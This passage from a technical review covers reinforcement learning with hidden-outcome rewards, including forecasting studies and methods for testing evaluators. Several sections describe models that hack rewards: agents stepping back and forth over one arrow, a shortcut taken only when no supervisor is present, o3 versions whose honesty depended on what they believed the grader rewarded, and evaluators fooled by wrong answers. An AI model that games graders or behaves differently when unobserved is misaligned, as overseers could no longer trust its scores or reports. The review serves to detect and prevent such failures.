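In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much random outcomes interfere with learning. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One condition rewarded the model according to how close it came to the correct number. A second treated that number as a percentage probability, so for a problem with the answer 40, the recorded result was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. Answering 40 still earned the highest reward on average, but the evaluator never compared the model's answer with 40. A third condition rewarded only the correct format.

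After 512 examples, the model gave the original answer about 75% of the time with exact rewards and about 65% with random results, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. With the format reward alone, it did so about 67.5% of the time. The model therefore learned no mathematics from the random results, and training on them may have made it somewhat worse.

Levy also tried training on real questions that had already resolved, with old versions of Wikipedia pages as evidence. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question, which Levy attributes to noise in the outcomes.

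The more successful experiment used current Polymarket prices as the record instead of outcomes. A price gives the same target however the event turns out, so luck in the outcome doesn't affect the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average loss, measured against the prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, a policy trained on this reward learns to predict the market, including its mistakes, and the test measured agreement with the market rather than accuracy about events.

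The trained models also depended heavily on the news summaries that another language model wrote for them. One summary wrongly implied that a market about the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would resolve to "yes". The policy forecast a 100% probability, while the market price implied 0.6%.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy expresses several reservations. Training used standard GRPO, which causes overconfidence because it divides by the standard deviation, and Levy believes this weakens the results for outcome-based training. In the maths experiment, overconfidence would push answers towards 0 or 100, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from noise. Overconfidence less obviously explains the forecasts of 50%.

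Levy also regrets not separating the training and validation questions by date. Four of the 512 summaries in the main experiment contained the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these four summaries could change the difference between two models by at most 0.039, much less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude.

### Future-as-Label

Turtel and colleagues found that noisy outcomes don't prevent learning. They trained the open language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions, ten times as many as Levy used. They used the logarithmic score as the reward and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

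A program generated the questions from news published before each forecast date. The policy received only sources from before that date, and the researchers excluded articles with missing or ambiguous timestamps. A separate language model looked up the outcomes without access to the forecasts. The training forecasts were dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all test forecasts February 2025 or later. One test set contained 500 questions generated in the same way, and the other contained 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus.

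| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained on forecasting | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

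On Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the generated questions, it improved the Brier score by 19% and cut the calibration error by about two thirds. The larger Brier improvement on questions written by people suggests that the policy had not just learned the style of the question-writing program.

The original model was a weak starting point, though. Forecasting 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.693. On both test sets, the original model's Brier score was barely better than this and its logarithmic score was worse, which is a sign of overconfidence.

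Some of the gain therefore came from better calibration. As a rough estimate, if every group of forecasts were off by the average calibration error, miscalibration would account for 0.047 of the original model's Brier score on Metaculus and 0.011 of the trained model's. The difference, 0.036, is just over half of the total improvement. The rest probably came from the policy getting better at telling which events were more likely.

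A simple correction to the original model's probabilities, fitted to the training outcomes, might have achieved much of the calibration gain without reinforcement learning, but the study did not include one as a baseline.

The protection against memorised outcomes is also less certain than the dates suggest. Turtel and colleagues say all the training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers have not published a cutoff. They released the model in April 2025, so its pretraining data could include some events from the start of the test period. The original model's poor scores suggest it remembered little about those events.

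### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues found evidence that a policy can learn the wrong rule when questions leak their answers. They had one language model generate open-ended questions from news articles and another select the best ones. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, even though the instructions prohibited this. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After they removed the leaks, training improved the model. Further filtering produced better results with only 10,000 questions.

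Chandak and colleagues trained the final 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 of these questions and 2,000 from Metaculus. To prevent leaks through search, they used fixed monthly collections of news and allowed only articles published at least a month before a question resolved. They tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that had supplied no training questions.

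On these questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters. It also gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, though somewhat fewer than the best models in the comparison. It had the highest accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark. Training improved its results on Metaculus questions, but a few larger models still did better. Training only on open-ended questions had not helped with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues trained on both kinds.

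The training also made the model better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning unrelated to forecasting, which means it had learned something about its own uncertainty that applied more widely. An overconfident model could achieve the same improvement just by lowering all its probabilities, so the trained model's greater accuracy on the forecasting questions is better evidence that it learned to reason about events.

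The dates of news articles remain a problem because some outlets report events late, so the answer to a question may already have been public on the supposed forecast date. Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest resolution date of each test question, but did not do this for the training questions because of the cost.

### Predicting which research idea works better

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained language models to predict which of two research ideas scored higher on a public benchmark. The policy reads a research goal and descriptions of the two methods. The dataset has 11,488 pairs. A prediction counts as correct only if the policy picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

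The policy received a reward of +3 for choosing the better idea and −3 for choosing the worse one. It could gain or lose another point depending on whether it marked its reasoning and answer in the required format. The reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning.

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning alone. Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but kept collecting the format reward. When they added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering.

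Training was more successful when the model first learned from a few examples of reasoning. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it then produced coherent explanations. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, its explanations became shorter and often superficial. For instance, one explanation was that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

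| Model | Main test | Other research fields | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the labels, without reasoning | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Example reasoning, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Example reasoning, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

The quality of a model's explanations was a poor guide to how well it predicted results. The model that stopped reasoning did about as well on the main test as the one with coherent explanations, and the model with superficial explanations did best on the other two tests. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone had therefore hacked the format reward without losing the ability to predict results, but it gave users no reasons for its predictions.

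The models may also have actually used a rule of choosing the "more recent" idea. Newer methods often beat older ones, and a policy might recognise a method's age from the techniques it uses. On the easiest pairs, all the trained models except the one that stopped reasoning did considerably better when the newer idea was the winner. Mule and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data and point out that recent ideas are often stronger.

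However, such models are meant to choose among new AI-generated ideas, which would all be equally recent, so a preference for newer methods would not help. On the test from other research fields, which used papers from 2024 onwards, the trained models' advantage over GPT-5 shrank to about three percentage points or disappeared. The narrower range of dates could explain this, but so could the change of field.

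### Do outcomes teach rationalisation?

A policy rationalises if it chooses an answer for one reason and then states another. Rewarding single outcomes might encourage this, because the reward depends on the answer regardless of the explanation. The superficial explanations in the research-idea study are consistent with this account. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also warn that a coherent explanation need not be faithful, since an agent can reach conclusions that its earlier steps do not support.

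A reward that ignores the explanation doesn't specifically favour a false one. Training will reinforce writing out the evidence if doing so helps the policy forecast. Otherwise, the explanation can shrink or drift, as it did for Mule and colleagues. Their results show that explanations can become empty, but not that outcome rewards make them dishonest, because the study did not test whether the stated reasons caused the predictions.

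Hindsight can enter more directly through the example reasoning. For one set of examples, Mule and colleagues took explanations from papers whose authors already knew which method performed better. The team acknowledges that researchers often gain such insights only after seeing the results. A policy trained to imitate these explanations learns to explain a result confidently before anyone has observed it.

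Another set of reasoning came from GPT-5, which compared 2,125 pairs. The researchers kept its reasoning only for the 1,369 pairs it got right. If GPT-5 knew the answer to some pairs and guessed the rest with even odds, it would have known about 29% of the answers and guessed another 36% correctly. More than half of the kept reasoning would then have come from lucky guesses. A model trained to imitate this reasoning scored 25.5% on the main test, about the same as chance.

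### Rubric rewards for forecasting

Developers can try to reward the reasoning itself. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions and identified errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Agents predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in those without.

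Chai and colleagues therefore trained a forecasting model with a reward that ignores the outcome. The model divides its research into segments and summarises its evidence and current forecast at the end of each one. Another language model grades each segment on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to two points each, so a segment with 24 of the 30 points receives a reward of 0.8. A segment with a serious error, such as an invented fact, receives −1.

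This reward doesn't favour lucky guesses, and the developer can compute it without waiting for the event. Chai and colleagues prove that it also makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction, if the grade equals the expected final reward given the work so far.

Their comparison gives some reason to doubt that condition. If errors don't make the outcome prediction less accurate, penalising them may not improve accuracy. The errors might still make the predicted probabilities worse, which would not show up when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. The 150 attempts also shared only 30 outcomes, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

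The results depended on how the agent worked and on the training algorithm. The market's Brier score on the 126 Polymarket questions was 0.134.

| Agent | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented research, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

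Training with PPO on the rubric rewards clearly improved performance on ForecastBench, another live benchmark. But when Chai and colleagues applied PPO to an agent without segments and graded each attempt as a whole, its accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 69.8% to 65.1%, or six fewer correct answers. GRPO improved the same kind of agent.

These comparisons do not include a model trained on outcomes, so they don't show that rubric rewards work better than outcome rewards. The grader can also have biases that a policy learns to exploit, as with the research plans described earlier. The trained agents' responses became 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The added length could reflect more careful reasoning or a grader that gives detailed responses higher scores, but the better Brier scores show that at least some of the training helped.

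### Visible rewards and hidden objectives in gridworlds

In the forecasting studies, the reward is computed from the hidden record. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, instead trained language models on a visible reward and used a hidden score only to check whether the models had done what the designers wanted. Their tasks are gridworlds, small maps on which an agent plans a route one move at a time.

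In one task, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for entering squares marked with arrows in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible reward rose to about 22, but their hidden score, which measures progress around the track, ended near 0. Before training, both scores were near the minimum and there was no such gap.

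Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the exploit early and never tried completing a lap, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy tries. But a policy that had discovered laps would have gained only about two points of visible reward. An untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did complete laps, and its visible reward was 24.1, compared with a hidden score of 48.4.

In another task, the agent can take a shortcut through a penalised area. The penalty lowers its visible reward only if a supervisor is present, but always lowers its hidden score. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Both had risen, so the model had become better at the task, but it still took the shortcut when no supervisor was present.

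Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. More detailed credit for individual steps, a longer history of past moves and a bonus for varied outputs also failed to prevent it. Training worked well in a task where the visible reward and the goal were the same.

The prompts never stated the goal, so the designers are partly responsible for these failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They did not repeat the training with that instruction, so it isn't clear whether the models would have learned to ignore it.

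### Reward-seeking

A policy may also learn the more general rule of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In their example, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4.

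Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how its work will be graded, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model is a reward-seeker or pursues the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes about the grader and measure the effect on its behaviour.

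1. They make two copies of the model.
2. They train one copy on invented articles and papers, according to which the grader rewards a certain style of code and the developer wants the opposite style.
3. They train the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style.

The grader gap is the percentage of programs that use the style in the copy whose grader rewards it, minus the percentage in the copy whose grader rewards the opposite. If these are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer instead of the grader would have a negative gap. The grader and the developer need to disagree because a model might otherwise adopt the style on the assumption that its users want it too.

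Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When the conflict was between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed comparatively small.

In one honesty test, a model promises not to use a restricted tool and later finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Such a model could pass an honesty test and still break its promises when it believed nobody was grading them.

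To check the measure, the researchers trained each model to please a particular authority. The measure correctly identified that authority for every model on short programming tasks.

The o3 results do not show that hidden records cause reward-seeking, because Højmark and colleagues describe the training only as focused on capabilities. But reward-seeking is still possible when records are hidden. If the assay gives false signals for chemicals that glow, a policy that tries to find active compounds and one that tries to match the evaluator may both learn to call those chemicals active. If both are told that the next evaluator will use a better assay, the first might change its predictions to match the chemistry and the second to match the new evaluator, so their answers could still agree. Their answers would differ if the chemists asked for true activity but both policies believed that the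 evaluator still used the old assay.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Anthropic reported in 2025 that learned reward hacking can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues found a narrower effect when they measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. For one coding style, the model based on GPT-OSS-120B had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Choosing a coding style is not an exploit, so the training had made the model more responsive to graders in general. The model based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and Redwood had also judged that it had learned the hacking less strongly.

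Both findings concern models that had already learned to hack, and neither shows that hidden records make such spread more likely. They are therefore relevant to a hidden-outcome reward mainly when the evaluator accepts errors the policy can learn to produce. Policies that earn their reward by forecasting well, as in Future-as-Label, may still learn a narrow rule or write poor explanations, but their training does not reward cheating.

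## How to test a hidden-outcome reward

Moya and colleagues proved that developers can't tell from training logs alone which accepted outputs are wrong, so they need tests that use other information. The cheapest tests come first because they can expose a bad reward before anyone pays for training.

### Baseline policies

Developers can start by scoring policies that can't do the task. A constant policy always gives the same answer, and a random policy picks answers at random. An input-blind policy can learn from past results but doesn't receive the task's input. The table compares simple baselines with Policy B from earlier, which labels 200 compounds active, including 80 of the 100 that are active.

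| Policy | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inactive" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "active" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| "Active" at random, 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

F1 combines the share of "active" answers that are right with the share of active compounds the policy finds. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active compounds and the accuracy on inactive ones. Policy B is well ahead on both measures, but not on plain accuracy.

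F1 works less well when positive results are common. If a share π of the items is positive, always answering "positive" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In the R-Judge benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that a policy that did this would outrank five of the 21 models tested.

A policy that does nothing is also worth scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and the evaluator checks only that the database hasn't changed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an evaluator that gave an empty file a perfect score even though its own validity check had rejected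 it.

An input-blind policy for the compounds might see only their row numbers. If it beats 90% accuracy on held-back rows, the row order probably helps predict which compounds are active, perhaps because the chemists listed the active ones together. Developers can also replace the input with noise, as *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) did with AI agents that analyse data. On six of 11 datasets, the agents' conclusions from the real data were not clearly distinguishable from those they drew from noise.

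Scripted policies of known quality can test whether the reward ranks policies correctly. Before testing any model, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) required a policy that knew the answer to beat a sensible rule of thumb, the rule of thumb to beat a naive method, and policies with deliberate biases to fail. In the choice version of the compound example, a script that keeps naming one active compound would reveal that the reward lacks a rule against repeats.

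These tests find rewards that are too easy to earn, but only by the strategies that somebody thought to script.

### Fuzzing the evaluator

Developers fuzz an evaluator by feeding it many altered answers that they know are wrong and counting how many it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested this method on evaluators for arithmetic, code and JSON tool calls (structured requests to other software). Ray altered the known answers to tasks in specific ways, such as putting the right number in the text but giving a different final answer. A flawed evaluator and a stricter one scored the same cases. The table shows averages over ten runs.

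| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the flawed evaluator | Accepted by the strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray deliberately put the bugs in the flawed evaluators and chose alterations to match them, so these rates don't show how often real evaluators fail. The zero rates apply only to the wrong answers Ray generated. The study is more useful for locating bugs. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the arithmetic evaluator's false acceptances from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest.

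Ray also tested existing software. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Developers should therefore also test correct answers and count parsing failures separately, since an evaluator that rejects everything also accepts no wrong answers.

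In a small simulation, a learner chose among fixed answer templates and used the flawed arithmetic evaluator's score as its reward. The learner's average reward reached 0.97, but the strict evaluator accepted only 17% of its answers. Ray did not train a language model, so the simulation shows that a learner can exploit such bugs but not how quickly a language model would.

The measured error rate also depends on which model looks for the errors. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write incorrect patches (code changes) that would still pass the tests for 49 software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. A low error rate measured with a weak model is therefore weak evidence that a stronger policy would find few errors.

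A passing patch may be correct even if the attacker meant it to be wrong. When Rajan did not show the attacker the reference solution, 31% of the attacker's supposed exploits were that solution. New tests need checking too, because 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference solution.

When the evaluator gives graded scores, developers can measure how often it prefers the worse of two answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this for models that explain why a program allowed or blocked an action. The program considers ten features, such as the user's role, and has few enough possible inputs that the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. One evaluator checked whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant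 ones. It preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs. An evaluator that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision did no better than chance, at 50.4%.

### Swapping the sealed records

Next, the team runs the swap test described earlier to check that replacing the evaluator's table doesn't change what the frozen policy does. If the agent normally sees scores between attempts, the team has to turn them off for this test, because a different table would legitimately produce different scores, and the agent could react to them.

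When the policy's outputs vary at random, the team can check whether its answers tend to change towards the table in use. Suppose the original and replacement tables disagree on 200 compounds, and the policy's answers differ between the two runs on 20 of those. If the policy is isolated from the tables, each change is equally likely to be towards the table in use or away from it. If 18 of the 20 changes are towards it, a leak is the likely explanation, because chance would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tests.

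*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes one leak that a swap would catch and one that it would miss. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Replacing the tests with differently named ones would have changed that feedback and exposed the leak. Another environment left the correct fix in the code's saved history, where the agent would have found it with or without the swap.

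Developers therefore also need to search everything the agent can read. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) did this with a program that flagged suspicious phrases. The program produced 348 warnings across seven tasks, but human reviewers found no real leaks. Often the agent had used the phrase "ground truth" for its own examples. Such a search can also miss an answer that is worded differently.

Another option is to plant a fake leak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on earlier work that hid a solution file in the environment and automatically recorded whether the agent read it. A planted leak shows whether an agent will take an answer it finds, but not whether the environment contains real leaks.

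### A second record during training

During training, the team can score the policy's outputs against a second record that never affects the weights. For example, the team could reserve 200 of the 1,000 compounds and test some of the others with a different assay. The reserved compounds would show whether the policy has memorised labels, and the different assay would show whether it has learned to predict false signals.

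Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each flawed evaluator's score and calculated the exact score of every output for comparison. One evaluator ignored irrelevant features, and the model trained on it learned to name more and more of them. After 150 steps, its reward on held-out cases was 0.940, but its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score averaged 0.871.

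A gap between the two scores can appear even when the model is improving. Another evaluator used an outdated copy of the program with one rule missing. Its scores ended about 0.3 below the exact ones, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and the model's exact score rose to 0.875. So the team should watch whether the second score is rising or falling, as well as how far it is from the reward.

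The ranking test run before training predicted which evaluators would do harm, but the amount of harm was hard to predict. Ignoring irrelevant features led to a loss of 0.218 points in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with different software and models. Similarly, Zhang's audit of coding tests predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, but not whether rewarding them would make the model worse.

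Like any reserved record, the second one becomes a less reliable test if the team uses it to make decisions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak grader did best on a separate health benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would be sensible, but the score at that step would be slightly inflated because developers picked it for being the highest.

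Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a policy, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on 200 reserved compounds. Each measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average. Versions of the same policy share many errors, so the best score would usually be less inflated. The inflation can grow again if the team changes the training in response to the score and repeats the process.

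*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to slow the overfitting that comes from reusing reserved data. The method compares a candidate's results on the training data and the reserved data, and releases information about the reserved data, with random noise added, only when the two differ substantially. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of overfitted candidates this method can handle grows only with the square of the number of reserved items. A simpler precaution is to keep one record for routine monitoring and another that the team opens once, at the end.

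### Predicting when hacking will start

Before running the full training, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking in *SimHack*. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. In their main coding environment, a model could earn full reward by writing weak tests for its own program.

For each training problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws outputs from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all the problems, because learning to hack one problem can make hacks more likely on others. They estimated these effects from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used them to make predictions for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The plans varied the order of the problems,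 the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem.

SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Five real runs of each plan gave worse estimates, off by 23.5% on average, because the onset varied widely between runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, so the simulator was also good at identifying the riskier plans. For one plan, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the outputs and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that plan, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

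Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training with these orders, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The simulator needs example runs with hacks already labelled, so it can estimate when a known exploit will spread but can't discover a new one. It also used the same set of problems throughout.

### New results and repeated measurements

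The strongest test for leaks after training uses results that did not exist when the policy produced its outputs. Comparing scores before and after a training cutoff is weaker, because recent knowledge can look like leakage.

The team would freeze the policy and have it choose 100 compounds from a new collection. Chemists would test those and another 100 chosen at random, without knowing which were which. If 40 of the policy's choices and 10 of the random ones were active, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. To find out whether forecasts change the results, the team could show chemists the forecasts for only a random half of the compounds.

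This test rules out copied and memorised results, but the new assay can make the same errors as the old one, so the team needs to repeat some measurements. If each measurement is independently wrong with probability *e*, two measurements of the same compound disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Disagreement on 19 of 200 compounds, or 9.5%, suggests an error rate of about 5%. Some of the repeats should use a different kind of assay, to catch consistent false signals such as those from glowing chemicals.

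### Does the agent use the results it is shown?

Some agents are supposed to learn from earlier results, such as the assays of compounds they have already chosen. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do by changing the history that the agent reads. It either swaps scores between actions or reorders the list while keeping each action with its score. An agent that uses the results should respond to the swapped scores but not to the new order.

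In a test with GPT-6 Astra on 24 debugging tasks scored by hidden tests, swapping the scores changed the first patch the agent tried in 60% of cases and its final choice in 17%. It also reduced the average hidden-test score from 1.000 to 0.875. Changing the order never affected the final choice. The agent was therefore using the recorded scores, though this doesn't show that it would use them well in a larger task.

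### An audit of the compounds

Suppose the trained policy agrees with the record on 930 of the 1,000 compounds, calling 60 of them active and 870 inactive. Chemists choose 300 of these 930 accepted answers at random and check them with a second assay that doesn't rely on light.

If a share *e* of the accepted answers is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is about (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *e* is 0.99%, so finding no errors puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Finding one error would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the second assay detected only 80% of errors, the limit after finding none would be about 1.2%.

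The limit applies to all accepted answers together. Only about 19 of the 300 would be "active" answers, so even if the audit found no errors, more than 10% of the accepted "active" answers could be wrong. Suppose ten of the 60 accepted "active" answers are false signals from glowing chemicals. Those ten are only 1.1% of all accepted answers but 17% of the ones chemists would act on. It would be better to check all 60 "active" answers and 240 of the "inactive" ones.

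A clean audit is also weak evidence about what further training will do. A random audit of 300 accepted outputs would miss an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of accepted outputs about 74% of the time, and the team would need to audit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the exploit's share then doubled every 50 training steps, it would reach half of accepted outputs after about 450 steps. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that rarely hacks at first can still discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly. The team should therefore repeat the audit during training, focusing on kinds of output that are becoming more common.

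Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding agent. On cases described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution. One language model judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. Both it and a second model judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one of the two judged 10.5% wrong. No person checked these judgements. Before auditing the compounds, the chemists should agree on whether, for example, an active compound that is too toxic to use counts as a success.

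An audit should also include some rejected outputs. Gabor and colleagues found attempts at reward hacking that failed even the visible tests, and an evaluator can also reject correct answers.

### Matching failures to tests

| Failure | Test that exposes it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A policy earns high reward without doing the task | Score constant, random, input-blind and scripted policies | Strategies that nobody scripted |
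| The evaluator accepts wrong answers | Fuzz it with known wrong answers | Kinds of error that nobody generated |
| The evaluator's record reaches the policy | Swap the sealed records | Copies elsewhere and memorised results |
| The agent's workspace contains the answer | Search everything the agent can read | Answers in unexpected places or different words |
| Reward rises while quality falls | Compare it with a second record | Errors that both records share |
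| Developers have overfitted the second record | Open another record once, at the end | Errors that all the records share |
| The policy has memorised results | Test it on results obtained after its outputs were fixed | Errors in the new measurements |
| A forecast changes the result | Show the forecast for a random half of cases | Influence that spreads to the hidden half |
| Measurements vary by chance | Repeat a sample of them | Errors that recur every time |
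| The assay gives consistent false signals | Use a different kind of assay | False signals common to both assays |
| The agent ignores the results it is shown | Swap the scores in its history | Poor use of the results |
| Accepted outputs fail the intended goal | Have experts audit a sample | Rare errors that later training amplifies |
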